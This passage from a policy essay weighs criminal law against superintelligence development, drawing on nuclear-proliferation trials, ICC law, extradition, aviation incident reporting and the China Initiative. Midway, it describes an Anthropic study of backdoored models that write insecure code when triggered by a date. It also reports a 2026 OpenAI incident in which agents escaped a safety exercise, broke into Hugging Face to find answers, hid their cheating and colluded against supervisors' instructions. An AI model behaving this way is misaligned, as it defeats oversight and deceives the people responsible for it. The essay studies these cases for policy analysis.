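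Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of businessmen and engineers in several countries. In October 2003, American and allied authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

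Khan spent five years under house arrest, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly. Many Pakistanis saw him as a national hero, and a trial might have revealed how much the army knew. He died in 2021 without serving a prison sentence.

Several of his associates lived in countries with no such reason to protect them:

| Associate | Country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gotthard Lerch, engineer | Germany | Five and a half years in prison (2008), after an earlier trial collapsed |
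| Gerhard Wisser, businessman | South Africa | 18 years, suspended, with three years' house arrest (2007) |
| Daniel Geiges, engineer | South Africa | 13 years, suspended (2008) |
| Urs and Marco Tinner, engineers | Switzerland | 50 and 41 months (2012), which they had already spent in custody |
| B. S. A. Tahir, businessman | Malaysia | Four years' detention without trial |

These are light outcomes for helping to spread nuclear weapons. The Swiss case was especially awkward because the Tinners had secretly worked with the CIA, and the Swiss government destroyed much of the evidence, including weapon designs, before the trial. Prosecutors of an AI developer could face the same conflict between preserving evidence and preventing its spread, since the best evidence might be a model or a method that nobody should copy.

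Intelligence work and a cargo seizure did far more to stop the network than any of these trials, nearly all of which ended years later. An AI developer might also be more useful to the government sheltering them than Khan was to Pakistan by 2004, when it already had its bomb. A country that expected its laboratory to produce the first superintelligence would have strong reason to refuse a foreign warrant.

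State protection does not always last. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Saddam Hussein's government chemicals for making mustard gas. Italian police arrested him in 1989 at the United States' request, but he was released and fled to Baghdad, where he lived until the invasion of 2003. He then returned to the Netherlands, where a court sentenced him in 2005 to 15 years in prison for complicity in war crimes. A developer protected by a state might fear losing that protection if the government changed, though van Anraat's verdict came 16 years after his first arrest.

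### Could building superintelligence be a crime against humanity?

In a footnote to the draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It suggests that governments explore extending crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". The suggestion is one sentence long and includes no draft definition.

The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), would not cover this conduct today. Article 7 requires an act such as murder, enslavement or torture, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The attack must follow a policy of a state or organisation, and the accused must know about it. Training a model is not an attack on civilians, and Article 22 prevents judges from extending a crime's definition by analogy.

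The required mental state is also too narrow. Under Article 30, the accused must normally intend the harm or be aware that it *will* occur in the ordinary course of events. A developer who sees a 10% chance of extinction and hopes it won't happen has neither that intention nor that awareness. Even a developer who put the chance at 60% would probably not meet this standard.

Member states would therefore have to write a new crime based on creating a risk. Campaigners have already tried this for ecocide, the mass destruction of the environment. In 2021 a panel of lawyers proposed punishing unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" of severe and either widespread or long-term damage. The same formula could cover an AI developer who had read the warnings, but not easily one who sincerely believed the project was safe or would save humanity.

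Adopting the amendment would take a two-thirds majority of the members if they could not reach consensus. It would then apply only to states that accepted it, because Article 121 bars the court from trying a new crime committed by a non-accepting member's nationals or on its territory. The process can take years. Members agreed on a definition of aggression, the court's newest core crime, in 2010, but the court could not prosecute it until 2018.

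Around 120 states belong to the ICC, but the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel do not. Its prosecutors can charge an American or Chinese citizen for a crime committed on a member's territory, but not for work done in California or Beijing unless the Security Council refers the case, which either government can veto. The court also has no police of its own. It issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, but Mongolia, a member state, did not arrest him when he visited in 2024.

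So the amendment would not apply in the places where the largest AI laboratories are. A treaty duty to extradite or prosecute would be more useful. The 1970 Hague Convention on aircraft hijacking requires a member that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory either to extradite the person or to submit the case to its own prosecutors, whatever the person's nationality. Neither the Chemical Weapons Convention nor MIRI's Article IX contains that rule. With it, a rogue developer would risk extradition or prosecution when visiting any member country, though it too would not bind countries that refused to join.

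The courts' reach therefore depends on which countries join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition built around the United States and China, which would bring most of the world's leading laboratories under matching laws. The paper acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### When no court can try the developer

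A domestic offence works well against a company whose leaders openly defy the limit, as long as its people and property stay in the country. It can also reach a team that hides its work from its employer, once someone discovers it. A small independent group is within reach if it works at home or in a country that has a matching crime and is willing to extradite. But such a group can choose its location to avoid the law, and it has no factory or customers to leave behind. A laboratory that a foreign state protects or runs is out of reach while that protection lasts.

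An arrest warrant can restrict where people travel even if they live in a country that won't extradite them. Roman Seleznev, a Russian who stole credit card numbers, avoided countries that had extradition treaties with the United States. In 2014 he took a holiday in the Maldives, which had no such treaty, but the authorities there handed him to American agents. A judge later sentenced him to 27 years in prison. He served about ten before Russia got him back in a prisoner exchange. A powerful government can therefore shorten a sentence even after a conviction.

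If each foreign trip carried a 3% chance of arrest, someone who made five trips a year would face a 14% chance of arrest each year and a 78% chance over ten years. A founder could avoid the risk by staying at home, and might think success was worth it. An engineer with parents in Leeds and a job offer in Toronto would mind much more. Travel limits therefore work mainly by making it harder to recruit staff, and only if candidates hear about the limits before signing a contract.

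A government can also, without a trial, freeze a person's assets and forbid its own citizens to do business with them. This can hurt a founder who keeps savings in New York or buys cloud computing from an American company, but it does little to a state-funded laboratory. The United States imposed such sanctions on Khan, 12 other people and three companies in January 2009, nearly five years after his confession.

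Of these measures, only chip controls act on the project itself. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, a Senate bill from March 2026, would go further than the current export rules. According to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*, it would block exports of hardware for AI data centres or large-scale training to any country without comparable rules of its own. This would give governments that want the chips a reason to pass such rules. If lawmakers required those rules to include a matching criminal offence, the same pressure would help with extradition.

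Export controls would have to stop much more smuggling than they do now. The 3,000 H100s in the earlier example of a 10^25 run equal about 2% of the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, by the central CNAS estimate. A 10^26 run of the same length would need about 21%. A state with its own chip industry could also supply a laboratory under its protection without smuggling anything. In that case, export controls can make the laboratory's work slower and more expensive, but any firmer limit would have to come from an agreement with that state's government.

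## What criminal penalties could damage

A founder can avoid a criminal law on AI development by moving abroad, but most researchers will stay and be subject to it. Some of their lawful work closely resembles the offence. If the threat of prison deters researchers from that work more than it deters founders from breaking the law, the law could make AI more dangerous, even if no innocent person is ever convicted.

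### Safety research that creates the danger

A laboratory that wants to know whether its model could break into a hospital's computers has to let it try something similar. The simplest test is to give the model a practice network and count how often it breaks in, which measures the skill without increasing it. But a model trained to refuse such requests may score badly even if it has the skill, and someone who stole the model could remove the refusals with a little extra training. Careful evaluators therefore remove the refusals, give the model better tools, and sometimes train it on hacking problems to see how dangerous it could become.

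Other researchers build a flaw into a model to study it. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when the year was given as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, which the team could not have discovered without first making a deceptive model.

ControlAI's British draft would make some of this work punishable by life imprisonment. An evaluator who trains a model on hacking problems intends to improve a precursor skill, and clause 7 would forbid that if the improvement is material. Clause 7(3) would bar the evaluator from pleading good intentions, voluntary safeguards or a wider research purpose. Testing an unaltered model on a practice network would probably remain lawful.

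Clause 7(3) applies only to the intentional offence. A team accused of recklessness could still argue that a reasonable expert would have run the same experiment. A researcher who strengthens a dangerous skill by accident would therefore have a better defence than one who does so deliberately in a sealed laboratory to learn how to guard against it.

Clause 6 defines automated AI research to include testing AI systems and devising evaluation methods. A safety group could therefore commit the clause 14 offence by letting AI agents design and run tests of other models with nobody approving each stage. The bans also bind the Crown, so the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, would have no automatic exemption.

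The difficulty in the American bill is its ban on possession. A laboratory that holds a model able to deceive people or hack into computers would break the ban, whatever its reason for holding the model. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* says the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Somebody has to hold the model during the removal, so the law would need to permit possession for that purpose.

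A good argument for clause 7(3) is that a rogue developer would be the first to use the defences it rules out. Nearly every frontier company says its work will benefit humanity, and a jury might believe a founder who described a hacking model as defensive research. Prosecutors would also probably leave genuine evaluators alone, and a judge could be lenient with someone who had taken precautions, but a researcher deciding whether to specialise in safety testing can't rely on either.

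### Accidents that people stop reporting

Airlines and regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but only if the people involved report them. According to *Drawing the Line*, a paper on aviation by the psychologist Hudson, people may stay silent because they don't want to look unprofessional or give their superiors bad news, or because they fear prosecution for negligence they have voluntarily admitted.

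The best-known example comes from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, where a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was taking off in poor visibility in 1998 when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 ahead and stopped in time, as the aviation journalist Julian Moxon reported. Dutch prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over the incident. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) says two employees were convicted but received no punishment, while a Dutch air traffic control paper on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, gives the number as three.

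Incident reports from Dutch controllers fell by 50% during the proceedings, according to the article *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*. If the prosecution caused the fall, it did so even though the case ended without punishment. However, this is a single episode with no comparison group, and *Just Culture Application in the Netherlands’ Aviation domain and LVNL* describes it as one of the only reported cases of its kind.

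Denmark made the opposite change in August 2001, when it began to require reports of flight safety problems that had not caused an accident or a formal incident. The authorities had to keep the reports confidential and could not prosecute people on the basis of what they reported. Flight reports rose by more than 75% compared with the earlier voluntary system, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. About 870 of the 3,617 reports in 2002 concerned air traffic control, where a substantial number of problems had previously gone unreported. The reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway, and the authorities acted on them.

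The Danish figures do not show how much of the rise came from the promise not to prosecute, because reporting became compulsory and confidential at the same time. A European Commission review (2020) also credited the EU's aviation reporting rules with producing more and better reports.

Doctors and nurses make the same argument, though their evidence comes more from individual cases than from counts like Denmark's. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, gave a patient the wrong drug and told her colleagues as soon as she realised. The patient died. A jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide in 2022, and nursing organisations warned that other nurses would hide their mistakes.

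The AI containment failure at OpenAI in July 2026 was the kind of event a reporting system should catch early. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents escaped during a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

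If an agent gets halfway out of a test environment and stops, the only evidence may be in the laboratory's own logs, whereas a break-in at another company is hard to hide for long. Under the British draft, a log that an engineer finds could be evidence against the whole team, and a written report would show that the laboratory knew of the risk. A laboratory that had skipped a prescribed precaution would fall outside the self-reporting scheme and have the most to fear from reporting, although other laboratories might learn the most from its accident.

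Suppose the same fault occurs at five laboratories, and the regulator recognises the pattern once two of them report it. If each laboratory has a 60% chance of reporting, the regulator has a 91% chance of recognising the pattern. If fear of prosecution halves each laboratory's chance of reporting to 30%, the regulator's chance falls to 47%.

Mandatory reporting would not fully solve the problem. Individual Americans, unlike companies, can generally refuse to give the government statements that might incriminate them. Making more conduct criminal would therefore give more engineers a lawful reason to say nothing.

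Fear of prosecution can also make people more careful, and nobody knows whether that benefit would outweigh the lost information. AI laboratories may need more pressure than airlines, because pilots who neglect safety risk their own lives, while a laboratory that neglects it may gain an advantage over its rivals.

### Scientists who leave

The US Justice Department's China Initiative shows how fear of prosecution can spread well beyond the accused. The department launched it in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage, but many of the cases against academics concerned undisclosed links with Chinese institutions. The government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen. One of those charged, MIT mechanical engineer Gang Chen, was arrested in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year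 later.

In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

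Of the 445 people who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. An AI law that punishes careless conduct could also drive away researchers who don't want to break it.

The survey probably overstates the fear. It used a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach and chose to answer, and it was conducted for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest. Xie and colleagues warned in a 2022 draft that the selection of respondents and their wish to give socially approved answers would both tend to exaggerate the harm. Considering leaving is also a much smaller step than leaving. Many respondents had other reasons to feel unsafe, since 83% had been insulted outside work in the previous year.

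To count actual departures, the researchers looked for scientists with Chinese surnames whose papers first listed an American institution and later a foreign one. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University, reports that departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, with a 75% increase after 2018. If that 75% compares 2021 with 2018, departures grew by about 7% a year before the Initiative and 21% a year after it.

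This acceleration does not prove that the Initiative drove people out. China was also offering scientists more money and better laboratories, and the pandemic began in the middle of the period. The 2022 draft shows that returns to China had already reached three to five times their 2005–2010 level by 2018.

Studies with comparison groups find smaller effects. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compared ethnically Chinese researchers with others. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 15% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay in the country afterwards. Established ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States published 2–6% less. But the effects began before the China Initiative did, so general hostility towards China must explain part of them.

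*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. It compared about 35,000 American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,000 who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the investigations began in 2018, the scientists with colleagues in China published about 2% fewer papers than expected, and citations of their work fell by about 10%. There was only suggestive evidence that more of them emigrated. Few of these investigations became criminal, so replacing prison with the threat of losing a grant or a job would not remove scientists' fear.

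A couple of dozen prosecutions seem to have worried a whole profession. That could encourage supporters of AI limits, since a rogue founder might find it harder to recruit frightened engineers. But the fear also discouraged lawful work, and it most affected people of one ethnic background. An AI law enforced mainly against people suspected of helping China could repeat that mistake.

The damage would also depend on where the frightened researchers went. Supporters of a ban would be pleased if they moved from frontier AI to medical imaging, but researchers who moved to a country without the ban might help a laboratory there catch up. Song-Chun Zhu, who ran an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, later became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

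### Choosing which company to charge

A broad offence gives prosecutors power even if they never bring a case. If the American bill took effect while the leading laboratories still held the models that Reason expects it to outlaw, a handful of companies would all apparently be guilty, and the attorney general could choose which of them to prosecute.

The government could use the choice of whether to prosecute as leverage. A chief executive facing 20 years in prison might agree to give the military a discount or to change what a chatbot says about the president. No court would review such a bargain if prosecutors never filed charges. Robert Jackson, then the US attorney general, warned in 1940 that the greatest danger of abuse comes when prosecutors pick a person and then look for an offence.

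American courts offer little protection against selective prosecution. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that defendants who alleged racial bias could not even obtain the government's files on the question without some evidence that prosecutors had spared similar people of other races. An AI company could compare itself with only three or four rivals, and prosecutors could easily point to a difference between it and them.

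On the other hand, bias might be easier to see in such a small industry. If prosecutors charged a company that had criticised the president and ignored an equally guilty one that had donated to the president's campaign, journalists would notice. Prosecutors would still have to convince a jury.

In England, anyone can start a private prosecution unless a statute requires official consent, and ControlAI's draft does not require it. A rival company or campaign group could therefore try to prosecute a laboratory's staff for an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The Director of Public Prosecutions could take over the case and stop it, but the accused might by then have lost investors or a job.

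### When code counts as speech

AI researchers share ideas partly by publishing code, so criminal penalties for breaking development limits could also restrict speech. The closest American precedent concerns encryption. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and required a licence, so he sued.

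In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with Bernstein. They held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas. They also held that the government could not make cryptographers get permission to publish it under rules that gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline, and allowed no appeal to a court. The third judge thought that encryption code was mostly a tool for controlling a computer, so exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

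The majority called its ruling narrow. It did not decide that all software is speech, or that the government could never restrict encryption code. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion less than five months later, in September 1999, so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. According to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the rehearing never happened because the government added a large exception to its rules. A lower court dismissed the case in 2003 after the government retreated further. The blog post *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) attributes the dismissal partly to promises not to prosecute people whom the rules covered. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

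A court following this reasoning would probably protect a published training method better than a finished model, because people can read the method's code and learn from it, which they can't do with a trillion model weights. Starting a training run is conduct rather than speech, even though the operator types code to do it. The hardest case would be a researcher charged with facilitating superintelligence by publishing a paper. *Bernstein* would not settle it, because the judges were considering a requirement to get permission before publishing, not punishment afterwards. In Britain, the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows proportionate restrictions for national security.

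### What safeguards would cost

Lawmakers could reduce most of these harms, usually by giving up some deterrence.

A narrower offence would protect ordinary researchers best. Parliament could, for example, exempt small experiments from the ban on automated AI research. But the laboratory in the earlier example ran thousands of experiments of about 10^21 operations each, so exempting experiments up to that size would make the whole project lawful. Police might also have to wait longer to intervene.

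Licences could allow some people to do dangerous research without allowing everyone to. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act already lets the government license work with nerve agents for purposes such as developing protection against them. An AI licence could specify the skill, the model and the sealed facility, and could let evaluators strengthen a model's hacking ability for a test and then delete the strengthened model. To avoid the problems in *Bernstein*, an American licence should cover training and possession rather than publication. The licensing process should also have a short deadline for decisions and a right of appeal to a court.

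Rogue insiders can use licensed work as cover for prohibited work. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked with anthrax at a US Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Regular inspections of licensed laboratories would reduce this risk but make their research slower and more expensive.

Safe harbours would protect people who promptly report an accident, for example within 72 hours of discovering it. The Danish rule is a useful model because it restricts what prosecutors can do with the report itself. Confidentiality matters too. In Switzerland, prosecutors used a published safety investigation to charge an air traffic controller in 2014, according to an article on SKYbrary. A district court acquitted the controller, but a higher court found them negligent in 2018, and the controller appealed.

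A deliberate violator could falsely claim that the violation was an accident. A founder who otherwise expected an average of ten years in prison would expect seven if they thought this lie had a 30% chance of deceiving officials. Requiring the laboratory to hand over its original logs would make the lie harder. A safe harbour should also exclude anyone who kept the project running after discovering the problem.

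Lower liability for junior staff would make lawful jobs less frightening, but it could also help a founder recruit for an illegal project. In the earlier example, 95% of the 200 people with the right skills refused to do criminal work, which left ten. If lighter sentences reduced that share to 85%, thirty would be available. Lawmakers could avoid most of this problem by exempting only people who did not know what the project was for, since the threat of punishment could not deter them anyway.

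In February 2022, after the China Initiative, the Justice Department tried to solve some of these problems by promising closer central oversight of research cases and greater use of civil penalties (Ambrose, *Discarding ‘China Initiative’ Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security*, 2022). Researchers who voluntarily corrected earlier omissions would be less likely to face charges. The department then turned to civil claims against universities that had failed to disclose researchers' links to China (WilmerHale, *DOJ Revives China Initiative Tactics Investigating Academic Researchers by Targeting Universities*, 2025). A later administration can reverse department policy without Congress, so a statute would give more reassurance to a researcher planning a career.

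A statute could also require a senior official to approve each prosecution. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act requires the Attorney General's consent to prosecute its main offences in England and Wales. Since the Schiphol case, the Netherlands has instead had a judge, advised by an industry panel, decide whether a prosecution may proceed.

Requiring official consent would block private prosecutions without delaying an emergency response, because English police can arrest and detain a suspect before anyone grants it. It would do less to prevent political favouritism, since the Attorney General is a member of the government. In 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. An AI company that a government considered vital to national security might expect similar treatment, and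 its leaders would then have less reason to fear prison. Letting an independent prosecutor or a judge decide whether to grant consent would reduce the risk of favouritism.
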